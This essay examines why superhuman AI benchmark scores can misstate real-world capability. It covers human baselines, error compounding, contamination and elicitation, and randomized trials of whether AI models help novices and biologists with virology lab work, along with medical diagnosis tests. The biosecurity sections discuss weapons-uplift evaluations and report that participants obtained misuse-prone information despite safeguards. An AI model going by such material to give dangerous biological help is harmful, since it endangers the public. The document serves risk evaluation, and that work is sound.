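# Why superhuman benchmark scores can misstate what AI systems can do in the world

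## What a test score says, and what lies between it and a real effect

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming problems, medical cases or puzzles, with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare AI systems with each other or with people. AI systems have overtaken human experts on many benchmarks, but the scores are often a poor guide to what the systems can do, though developers and governments use them that way. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, prepared by more than a hundred experts, found that evaluation techniques often fail to anticipate real-world performance, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. This matters for safety because a system may be far better than people at one narrow skill long before it is better at everything. How much harm it could do at that stage, whether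 a criminal uses it or it pursues aims its makers never intended, depends on how much that skill can change in the world.

An AI system has a superhuman score when it scores higher on a benchmark than human experts who took the same test under the same rules, for example 95% on a 200-question tax exam where a town's tax advisers average 80%. An uplift trial would give the system to a randomly chosen half of the town's shopkeepers to help with their tax returns, then compare their returns with those of the other half. The trial's endpoint is the result it sets out to compare, in this case mistakes per return. If the returns with AI help contain fewer mistakes, the difference is the uplift, the improvement in people's results when they have AI help. The system's autonomous performance is what it completes with nobody doing any part of the work, such as filing a return from a shoebox of receipts.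 A deployment record is evidence from actual use, such as the tax office's record a year later of returns accepted, corrections and fines.

Leverage, or usable power, is how much a skill changes what a person, an organisation or an AI system can bring about in the world. An AI system's skill at tax returns, for example, might save shopkeepers a lot of money or take clients away from their advisers. It might also change very little, if the hard part of a shopkeeper's tax return is finding the receipts.

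### Which experts, and with how much time

The human score on a benchmark depends on choices about who takes the test, how long they get and which tools they may use. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, by the research group Epoch AI, shows how much these choices matter. In 2025 Epoch AI brought about forty strong mathematics undergraduates and subject specialists to a competition at MIT and split them into eight teams. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 questions from FrontierMath, the group's benchmark of hard mathematics, with internet access but no generative AI. The average team solved 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model long since superseded, solved 22%, a lead of less than one question.

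So the model beat the average team, but if a question counts as solved when any of the eight teams solved it, the humans scored about 35% and the model lost. Neither figure is clearly the right one. No team had specialists in all four advanced fields, which lowers the average, while counting any team's success gives people eight attempts against the model's one. Epoch AI also reweighted the results to match the full benchmark's mix of difficulty, which raised the human range to between 30% and 52%. But the same adjustment put o4-mini at about 37%, when its measured score on the full benchmark was 19%, and Epoch AI doubted the method. The teams would probably also have scored higher with more time.

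Other baselines come from different groups of people. For ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Its baseline is the median number of moves among those who finished a level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer moves than that on 96% of levels, so it beat the typical finisher, who was no expert. By contrast, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares models with the five fastest people to solve each problem on a popular puzzle site, some of whom may have used AI themselves. The same doubt applies to six research tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper behind the "time horizon" measure of AI progress. The human participants had eight hours and access to AI tools on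 those tasks, which may have made their results harder to match.

A human baseline can also be too low. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, calls for reports to describe who took the test, how long they had, what resources they could use and what motivated them. These details matter because any model looks better when compared with people who were bored or ill-equipped. Few benchmark papers give this much detail. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images as well as text. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

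### The links between a score and an effect

Between 95% in the exam hall and any change in the town lie several links, and one weak link can undo the rest.

A test must first sample the skill it is meant to measure. Psychologists call this construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the thing of interest. One of its examples is GSM8K, a set of school word problems used to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The model gives a short answer, which is scored by exact match with the key. A high score is good evidence about school word problems and weaker evidence about reasoning in general. Small features can also make a test unrepresentative. For example, exams that ban calculators use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on them would not predict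 how well it handles less convenient numbers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can be perfectly repeatable and still leave out much of the skill.

The skill then has to hold up on untidy tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, consists of 500 real repairs to open-source software, which makes it more realistic than most, but Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that it covers only a small part of a programmer's work. All 500 tasks come from twelve projects, and nearly half come from a single one. The benchmark's makers kept only problems with a clear description and an unambiguous fix, while working programmers get many requests that nobody has described clearly. About nine in ten of the tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour.

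After that, either a person has to draw the skill out or the system has to act alone. A shopkeeper who doesn't know that the tax rules treat a delivery van specially won't ask about the van, so the system never gives an answer it would have got right in the exam. Trials with novices in a biology laboratory test this link directly. The system or somebody else also has to do the other steps of the job. Finally, the finished work has to change something. For example, the shopkeeper will still be fined if a correct tax return arrives after the deadline.

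Medicine has had a formal version of this chain since 1991, when Fryback and Thornbury set out a hierarchy of evidence for medical imaging. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos et al., 2025) applied an adapted version to AI products. The lowest two levels cover technical feasibility and the software's accuracy on its own. The higher levels cover, in order, its effects on radiologists' diagnoses, on treatment, on patients' health, and on costs and benefits to society. Of 173 products certified for sale in Europe by March 2023, 66% had peer-reviewed evidence, and 31% had evidence above the lowest two levels. The other 69% may work well in a clinic, but no published study had tested whether they do.

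Because each link between a test score and a real effect is necessary, a low score is stronger evidence against an effect than a high score is for one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives the example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. Answering such questions is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores below human novices very likely lacks the dangerous skill, while a score above theirs is only slight evidence that a model has it. This reasoning holds only if the low score reflects the model's best effort, which is often in doubt.

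### Twenty steps at 95%

An accuracy of 95% would look excellent on an exam, but a system that gets each step of a 20-step job right 95% of the time would finish the job only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). This assumes that a single failure ruins the job, that failures are independent, and that nobody can repair them.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reverses this calculation to find how long a task a system can complete. If q is the chance of getting each step right, the chance of finishing falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln q steps. That is about 13 steps at 95%, 69 at 99%, and nearly 700 at 99.9%. Raising single-step accuracy from 95% to 99% therefore makes the feasible task about five times as long, so a small gain in score near the top of the scale can conceal a large gain in what a system can finish.

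Checking for errors and retrying failed steps can greatly raise the success rate. Suppose a person or the system itself notices half of the failed steps and can retry each one once, again with a 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.95, about 97.4%, and the whole job succeeds 59% of the time. If every failure is noticed, the whole job succeeds 95% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports an extreme case, in which a system completed a million steps without a mistake by splitting the task into the smallest possible pieces and correcting errors along the way. Few real jobs can be divided so cleanly, and in many of them errors are hard to notice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a collection of 2,518 recorded runs in which AI agents rarely caught their own errors and often failed to recover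 from the first one. Retrying can also be slow or impossible. A program that crashes can run again in a second, but a ruined cell culture may set the work back a week, and a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover.

Real failures are not independent either. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on simulated office software, first on single tasks and then on chains of up to 20 linked ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single tasks. If failures were independent, it would have passed about 35% of the longest chains, but it passed 72.7%. One likely reason is that a model that copes with the early part of a given simulated system tends to cope with the later parts. The other is that the grader checked only the end result of a chain and the earlier steps on which that result depended, so errors in other steps could go uncounted. How much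 of the gap each explains is unknown. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of earlier studies, reports the opposite pattern, in which agents make most of their individual moves correctly but still fail the whole task, and long runs go wrong faster than a constant error rate would predict. The 36% is therefore best treated as a reference point, since real jobs fall on both sides of it.

The office-software test also shows why it matters whether a person checks a system's work. Wan and colleagues ran every task five times. All 19 models solved between 85% and 92% of the tasks in at least one of the five attempts, but the share they solved in all five ranged from 42% to 86%. The choice of model would matter little to someone who can review five attempts and keep the best, but it would matter much more to a firm that lets a system issue refunds unattended.

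### When the skill is only part of the job

Speed obeys a different rule. If a skill takes up a share p of the working time, and AI makes that part s times faster, the job now takes (1 − p) + p/s of the time it used to take. The whole job therefore speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a tax adviser spends 30% of the week applying tax rules and the rest chasing documents, calming clients and talking to the tax office. An AI system that doubles the speed of applying the rules makes the adviser 1.18 times as fast overall, and one that makes it ten times as fast gives 1.37 times. If applying the rules took no time at all, the adviser would be 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as fast, and no improvement in the system's exam score could raise that limit. For an adviser who spends 90% of the week on the rules, the same tenfold gain gives 5.3 times. Beyond a certain point, the overall gain depends far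 more on how much of the job AI can take over than on how superhuman it is at that part.

Gene Amdahl applied this reasoning in 1967 to computers with several processors, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), on human effort in AI-assisted work, cites his paper. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that set out to double its output with AI coding tools. It estimates that a developer's own use of the tools raised that developer's output about 1.5 times. If the formula held exactly, that gain would mean AI had sped up at least a third of the work. Total output rose 2.09 times, but the rest of the increase reached all developers at once in early 2026, and how much of it came from AI cannot be determined from the data. Conditions were close to a best case, with unlimited tool budgets and a strong push from management, and the study counted activity without its later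 downsides.

The formula rarely holds exactly, because it assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. When one part of a job takes almost no time, they tend to do more of it. The formula also leaves out anyone who could not do the job before. For a shopkeeper who could never afford an adviser, 1.43 does not measure the gain from a passable tax return.

### Why scores come out too high or too low

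The best-known reason for an inflated score is contamination, which means that a model's training data contained the test questions or something close to them. Models did significantly worse on newly written problems in the style of GSM8K than on the originals, and Bean and colleagues think contamination is the likely cause. Contamination can happen without any intent to cheat. The software projects in SWE-bench Verified are public and half of its problems date from 2020 or earlier, so the training data of any model trained on public code probably includes them.

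Lenient grading inflates scores too. Most coding benchmarks run a set of automated tests on the finished work, and as Brand and Denain note, a repair can pass all of them while introducing a bug that none of them covers. Graders can also make mistakes that automatic validation misses. Wan and colleagues put their grader through several rounds of such validation, then had a reviewer try to fool it, and the reviewer got it to accept a wrong answer or reject a right one six times.

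Scores can also be too low, most often because of weak elicitation. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and effort used to get a model's best performance. Much of it lies in the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in many steps. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at simple puzzle games. The benchmark's standard scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and, in long games, the oldest moves as well, so the model had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deleted history with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in that result, but ARC Prize later saw the same effect with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% on the standard scaffold and 99.9% on one that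 used its maker's own memory features.

ARC Prize reasonably keeps the plain scaffold so that it can test every company's model under the same conditions. But the higher figure is the better guide to what a model can do in practice, since anyone who wants results from the model will run it with the settings that work.

Flawed questions lower the highest score a system can realistically reach on a test. Brand and Denain checked by hand 40 of the SWE-bench Verified problems that none of five leading systems had solved. They judged 14 invalid because the description was unclear or the tests required something it never mentioned. They estimate that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark is flawed in this way, so a system that scores 92% may have little room to improve its score.

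Even a sound benchmark can saturate, which means the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. A superhuman score doesn't imply saturation, because models can all outscore human experts and still differ clearly from one another. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks. It divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would produce. From this ratio, R, it computed an index, exp(−R²), that approaches 1 as the leading models become indistinguishable. The index was 0.7 or higher on 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

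That count depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To stop the largest benchmarks from dominating, they treated a test with n questions as if it had only √n, which makes chance look more important than it usually is. When they used the full n, the benchmarks kept nearly the same ranking, but only 18% stayed in the same band out of five. So the evidence that some benchmarks are much more saturated than others is stronger than the evidence for the figure of 29.

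Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation can be good news, because if the test was valid, the models have mastered the task. But saturation can also hide important differences between systems. On a test of 100 single steps, a system with 99% accuracy and one with 99.9% will often get the same score, even though, by the calculation above, the second can handle jobs ten times as long.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

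Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark makers deal with such problems. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language technology conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 expert reviewers read the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Just over half of these papers (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Most (78.2%) defined the ability in question, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. In 27.0%, the researchers chose at least some of the tasks because they were easy to obtain. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models, so readers of the other papers cannot tell a real lead from luck. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting.

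The review's exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers who read the same 46 papers had an agreement score of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and a paper that gives no evidence of validity may still describe a valid test. But the reviewers are unlikely to have been far wrong about whether a paper reported a human score, and only 32.4% of papers compared AI results with one. For the other two thirds, anyone who claims that an AI system beats experts is relying on a human baseline from outside the paper.

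## Virology tests and novices in a laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test has a demanding human baseline. Götting and colleagues published the test in 2025 to measure how well AI models can help with practical work in virology. Its questions concern troubleshooting, such as working out why an experiment has failed. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), who used the test in their own experiment, describe its format in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and an answer has to identify all the true ones. The experts who set the baseline had never seen the questions. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues.

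In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the virologists tested on questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models. Later models have extended the lead. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 57.4%, compared with an expert baseline of 22.1%.

The marking makes the gap between the model and the experts look wider than it is, because a question counts as correct only if every statement in it is judged correctly. If every question had six statements and each judgement were independent, the experts' score of 22.1% would mean they judged about 78% of the statements correctly, since 0.78 to the sixth power is roughly 0.22. The model's score of 57.4% would mean it judged about 91% correctly. The model would still have a clear lead, with fewer than half as many mistakes, but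 the experts would know much more than a score of 22% suggests.

The questions also leave out much of the work. Experts wrote them in technical language, so the model receives problems in which somebody has already noticed the relevant facts and described them well. A novice would have to do that alone and then carry out the advice by hand. A virologist with a failed experiment would probably ask a colleague and spend more than half an hour on the problem.

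### 153 novices over eight weeks

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices in a laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people each attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. About four in five were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

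The study randomly assigned 77 novices to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The internet group could search, watch videos and read forums, but not post on them. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI models before being assigned to a group, so that the groups would start with similar skills.

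The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Before the work began, the researchers registered success at all three core tasks as the trial's endpoint. They told participants the goal of each task and gave almost no other instructions. Participants had to find a procedure, learn the equipment and pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

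Active Site, the non-profit organisation that ran the trial, gives these success rates:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (follow-up) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

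Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal, so the trial gives no reason to think AI made people worse at the tasks.

The clearest sign of uplift came from cell culture, the task of keeping human cells alive and growing. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in AI's favour about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit for a significant result. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. But Hong and colleagues compared the groups on several tasks, and the more comparisons a trial makes, the more likely it is that one will show a benefit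 by chance.

People with AI also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the final one of the DNA task. The step results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has completed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries forward. A statistical model that accounted for this order estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people advance.

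Because the numbers were small, the team also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, so that tasks with many successes could inform the estimates for those with few. They estimated that AI access made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). Hong and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the endpoint they had registered. Still, these estimates fit the rest of the data better than either no effect or a large effect would.

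### Why so few finished

Almost nobody had expected such low completion rates. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The 17 virologists were the furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, were the closest, at 8% and 16%. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% and 40.4%.

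Nearly everyone failed at two of the core tasks, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Active Site deliberately made the trial hard because it wanted to know what novices could do without a teacher, and eight weeks is a short time to learn several techniques from scratch. Hong and colleagues think the procedures were much harder for beginners than their expert advisers and pilot tests had suggested.

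The few who finished may have been unusually able. Nobody could start on virus production before succeeding at cell culture, so completing the core meant succeeding at both the DNA task and the virus task. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, about 3% of the AI group (0.16 × 0.18) and 2% of the internet group (0.18 × 0.12) would have completed the core. The actual rates were about twice as high in the AI group and three times as high in the internet group, which suggests that the same people tended to succeed at both. This evidence is weak because only nine people finished. But in the internet group, people who did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning were also more likely to succeed at cell culture, and the pattern in the AI group was similar, though not statistically significant.

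Cell culture, by contrast, proved easier than expected. Biologists often learn it from a mentor because it depends on clean technique and on recognising healthy cells by sight, but more than half of the people who had only the internet succeeded. Good free videos are available online, so a model has less to add.

### Wrong answers, and questions nobody asked

People in the AI group sent the models an average of 23 messages each per day. The models gave them usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture. For the DNA task, people needed the models to analyse genetic sequences and recommend specific materials, and the answers were often wrong. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without it, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often.

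Weak elicitation was probably part of the problem too. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. In METR's article, one of the trial's senior authors suggests that many participants were slow to learn how to use the models well. Yet those who used the models most, or uploaded more images, did no better at cell culture than the others. So if elicitation was the obstacle, using the models more in the same way would not have been enough. Participants would have needed to ask better questions and spot bad replies, which is hard for a novice.

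Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. That makes sense for work that requires learning how to hold a tool or what a healthy dish of cells looks like. Between the second week and the last, the AI group came to think the models helped less, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

A later analysis attributes more of the novices' failures to the models. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and other researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND re-examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They looked at the part of the DNA task that people do at a computer, choosing which materials to combine and how. By the original count, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had requested the right ones. Only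 12 of the 77 completed the task, so a lack of manual skill seemed to have stopped most of them.

But many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the right materials with the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 succeeded. The success rate at the bench was therefore up to 41%, compared with 21% when all 56 are counted.

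The 29 may have been more careful than the rest, so 41% is probably too high for everyone. Even so, about half of those who attempted the task failed at a stage that required no manual skill, where a model with expert scores should have been most useful. The notebooks support the explanation that the models' advice was often wrong, although the trial is often cited as proof that laboratory skill cannot come from text.

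### What the null result cannot exclude

The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect on its endpoint. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group to tell a success rate p₁ from a success rate p₂:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If AI doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the formula gives about 320 people per group, but the trial had about 77. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

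The 95% interval for the effect on the endpoint runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

The median forecasts of 12% without AI and 27% with it imply that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely. That ratio lies inside that interval, so the trial did not refute the forecasters' view of how much AI helps in relative terms. The surprise was how few novices succeeded with AI, since four successes in 77 are hardly compatible with a true rate above about 13%. The virologists were the worst at predicting the rates, but they expected the smallest relative gain, a ratio of 1.33, which is almost exactly what the pooled model later estimated for the core tasks.

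Absolute success rates matter a great deal in judging danger. If AI doubles one person's tiny chance of success, that chance is still tiny, but this is less reassuring if many people try. After Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the trial's outcome, their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a very large outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the forecasters put the chance at 0.7%.

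The conditions of the trial may have made novices look either more or less capable than they would be elsewhere. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the work and never asked anyone to join the tasks into one continuous project. Someone acting alone would not have these advantages. But a determined person could also take longer than eight weeks, study at night and ask other people for help, which the participants could not do. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

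### The same models, with the work on a screen

Zhang and colleagues gave novices many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Their tasks were also about biology, but people could do them entirely on a computer. Ten people with backgrounds such as English or philosophy answered written questions from six benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47, with scientific or technical training and some programming experience, did longer projects, either with AI or without it. Most of them did only one. People had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

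Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were on average 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also report a gain of roughly four times in the most extreme case, a test about human pathogens. The average would normally be smaller than the extreme, so 4.16 may be a ratio of odds, which comes out larger than a ratio of percentages. The gain was large either way. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline.

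That comparison favors the novices, because the experts had no AI and at most half an hour per question, while the novices had ample time. The written tests relied on only ten people, and a few participants found some questions online, though only for two public benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting answers early for one of these benchmarks.

The AI models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. When the task is to produce an answer, a person can match the model's score by handing in its answer every time, so people who score lower have asked badly or overruled good advice. On such tasks, an uplift study mostly measures how good the model is and how faithfully people copy it. Laboratory work can't be done by copying an answer, because the person also has to keep the cells alive.

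The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. They used models of the same generation, so newer technology cannot explain their different results. AI gave novices much of an expert's ability to answer questions about virology but little of the ability to do the laboratory work. Being able to answer such questions is still useful to someone with harmful aims, and nearly 90% of Zhang and colleagues' participants reported little difficulty in obtaining information with potential for misuse, despite the models' safeguards.

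### A pilot at Los Alamos

One other laboratory trial looks more favourable to AI, but it had only ten participants. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1, a model older than o3, and five had only the internet. Their task was a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria.

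On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the task, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five with AI had succeeded, compared with either two or three of the five without it (the paper is inconsistent on this number). Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which would tend to narrow the gap between the groups.

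In early tests, the researchers saw a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound repeatedly tell people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The text-based o1 seemed to avoid this error, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that any uplift stands out. Hong and colleagues' trial shows the drawback. When almost nobody in the AI group completes the task either, completion rates reveal little about uplift, and the evidence has to come from intermediate steps. Romero-Severson and colleagues would accept this, since they doubt that formal significance tests suit such studies at all and would rather have detailed records of where people fail and why.

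### Would newer models do better?

The most obvious objection to Hong and colleagues' trial is its age. The participants used models from mid-2025 and got access to two newer ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, only in the last weeks. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that spoiled the DNA task, and that they handle poorly written questions much better than the older models did. Both changes would help novices most.

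A rough calculation suggests how much this might matter. If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded at the bench, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. If virus production had stayed just as hard, about 10% of people might have finished the core tasks, twice as many as did. The true figure could be higher, because better models would presumably help with virus production too, or lower, because those who failed at the computer may also have been less able at the bench. If 10% is about right, a repeat of the trial would need some 800 to 1,000 people per group to distinguish it from 6.6%.

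The forecasters expected less than that. After they learned the 2025 result, their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in a repeat with 2026 models, rising to 11% by 2030. They made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many people failed because of bad advice.

No research group appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, which helps explain the delay. The newer evidence comes from benchmarks. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in which a model interprets raw experimental data. The tasks were created partly because existing tests use images chosen for scientific papers, and so may miss the ambiguity of daily laboratory work. They test a model's advice more realistically,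 but they don't involve novices acting on it.

### Trained biologists

Another objection is that novices are the wrong people to test. Someone with training knows what to ask, notices wrong answers, and may be missing only one piece of knowledge. If so, models will become dangerous in the hands of experts well before they help beginners, and a trial with beginners would reveal the danger too late. Hong and colleagues accept part of this argument and think the difference in expertise may explain why other studies have found that AI speeds up trained researchers' work.

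The evidence on experts comes mostly from trials in which participants write a plan and graders judge it, but nobody carries it out. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on tests and risks published with the model, includes two such trials, one on a virology procedure and one on a catastrophic scenario. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an earlier trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without a version of Claude that had no safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the results.

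The 2026 participants were biologists with doctorates but no expertise in weapons. *RSP Evaluations* reports that in the virology trial, those who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, and nobody produced a complete procedure. The average was 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the still older Opus 4.5. Some of these differences may be noise, since participants made fewer errors with Opus 4.5 than with the newer Opus 4.6. *CB Threat Models*, a companion summary, reports that in the catastrophic scenario, no plan both drew heavily on the model and looked workable to the expert graders.

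These results suggest that expert uplift is real but incomplete, and Anthropic's later statements are consistent with this. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced people who want to do harm, although it judged the model to be below its threshold for novel weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described remaining weaknesses that limit how far the model can replace scarce human expertise. Both are judgements by the company that sells the models, based on many kinds of test. A critical error on paper may be one that a skilled biologist would notice and correct at the bench, or one that would ruin months of work.

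Novices are still worth testing too. They far outnumber trained biologists, so even a small chance of success for each could add up. They are also easier to compare, because beginners vary less than experts, who range from new graduates to professors with twenty years in the field. METR expects trials with experts to be considerably harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define, and it wants pilot studies to start now.

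Experience in ordinary science gives some reason to expect that experts, too, will gain less from AI in laboratory work than in desk work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

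## Medical exams, patients and clinics

Researchers have tested AI's diagnostic skill on exam questions, in simulated cases, with members of the public and in working clinics, and its advantage shrinks along the way. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. But an exam question provides the relevant symptoms and test results, while a doctor has to discover them, and each finding changes which question is worth asking next.

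*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a test, built at Microsoft from 304 difficult *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, that includes gathering the evidence for a diagnosis. The player, a physician or an AI system, starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file acts as gatekeeper and releases a finding only when the player asks for it. If the player orders a test that the real doctors never ran, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because replying "not available" would hint that the player was on the wrong track. Another model marks the diagnosis and accepts it if it would lead to largely the same care as the correct one.

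Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors who list the most likely diseases, choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis, watch the costs and check for consistency. The Chinese site DoNews (2026) describes a simulated patient with weak legs, repeated falls, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. Working without MAI-DxO, GPT-5 investigated nerve diseases. MAI-DxO found that the patient had had gastric bypass surgery and ate little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

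Microsoft published its latest results in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system solved 83% of the journal's cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. Park (2026) reports on the Korean news site iNews24 that physicians without such materials solved 22%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

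### What the simulation leaves out

The physicians were generalists working alone. Sizov (2026) points out on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or teams.

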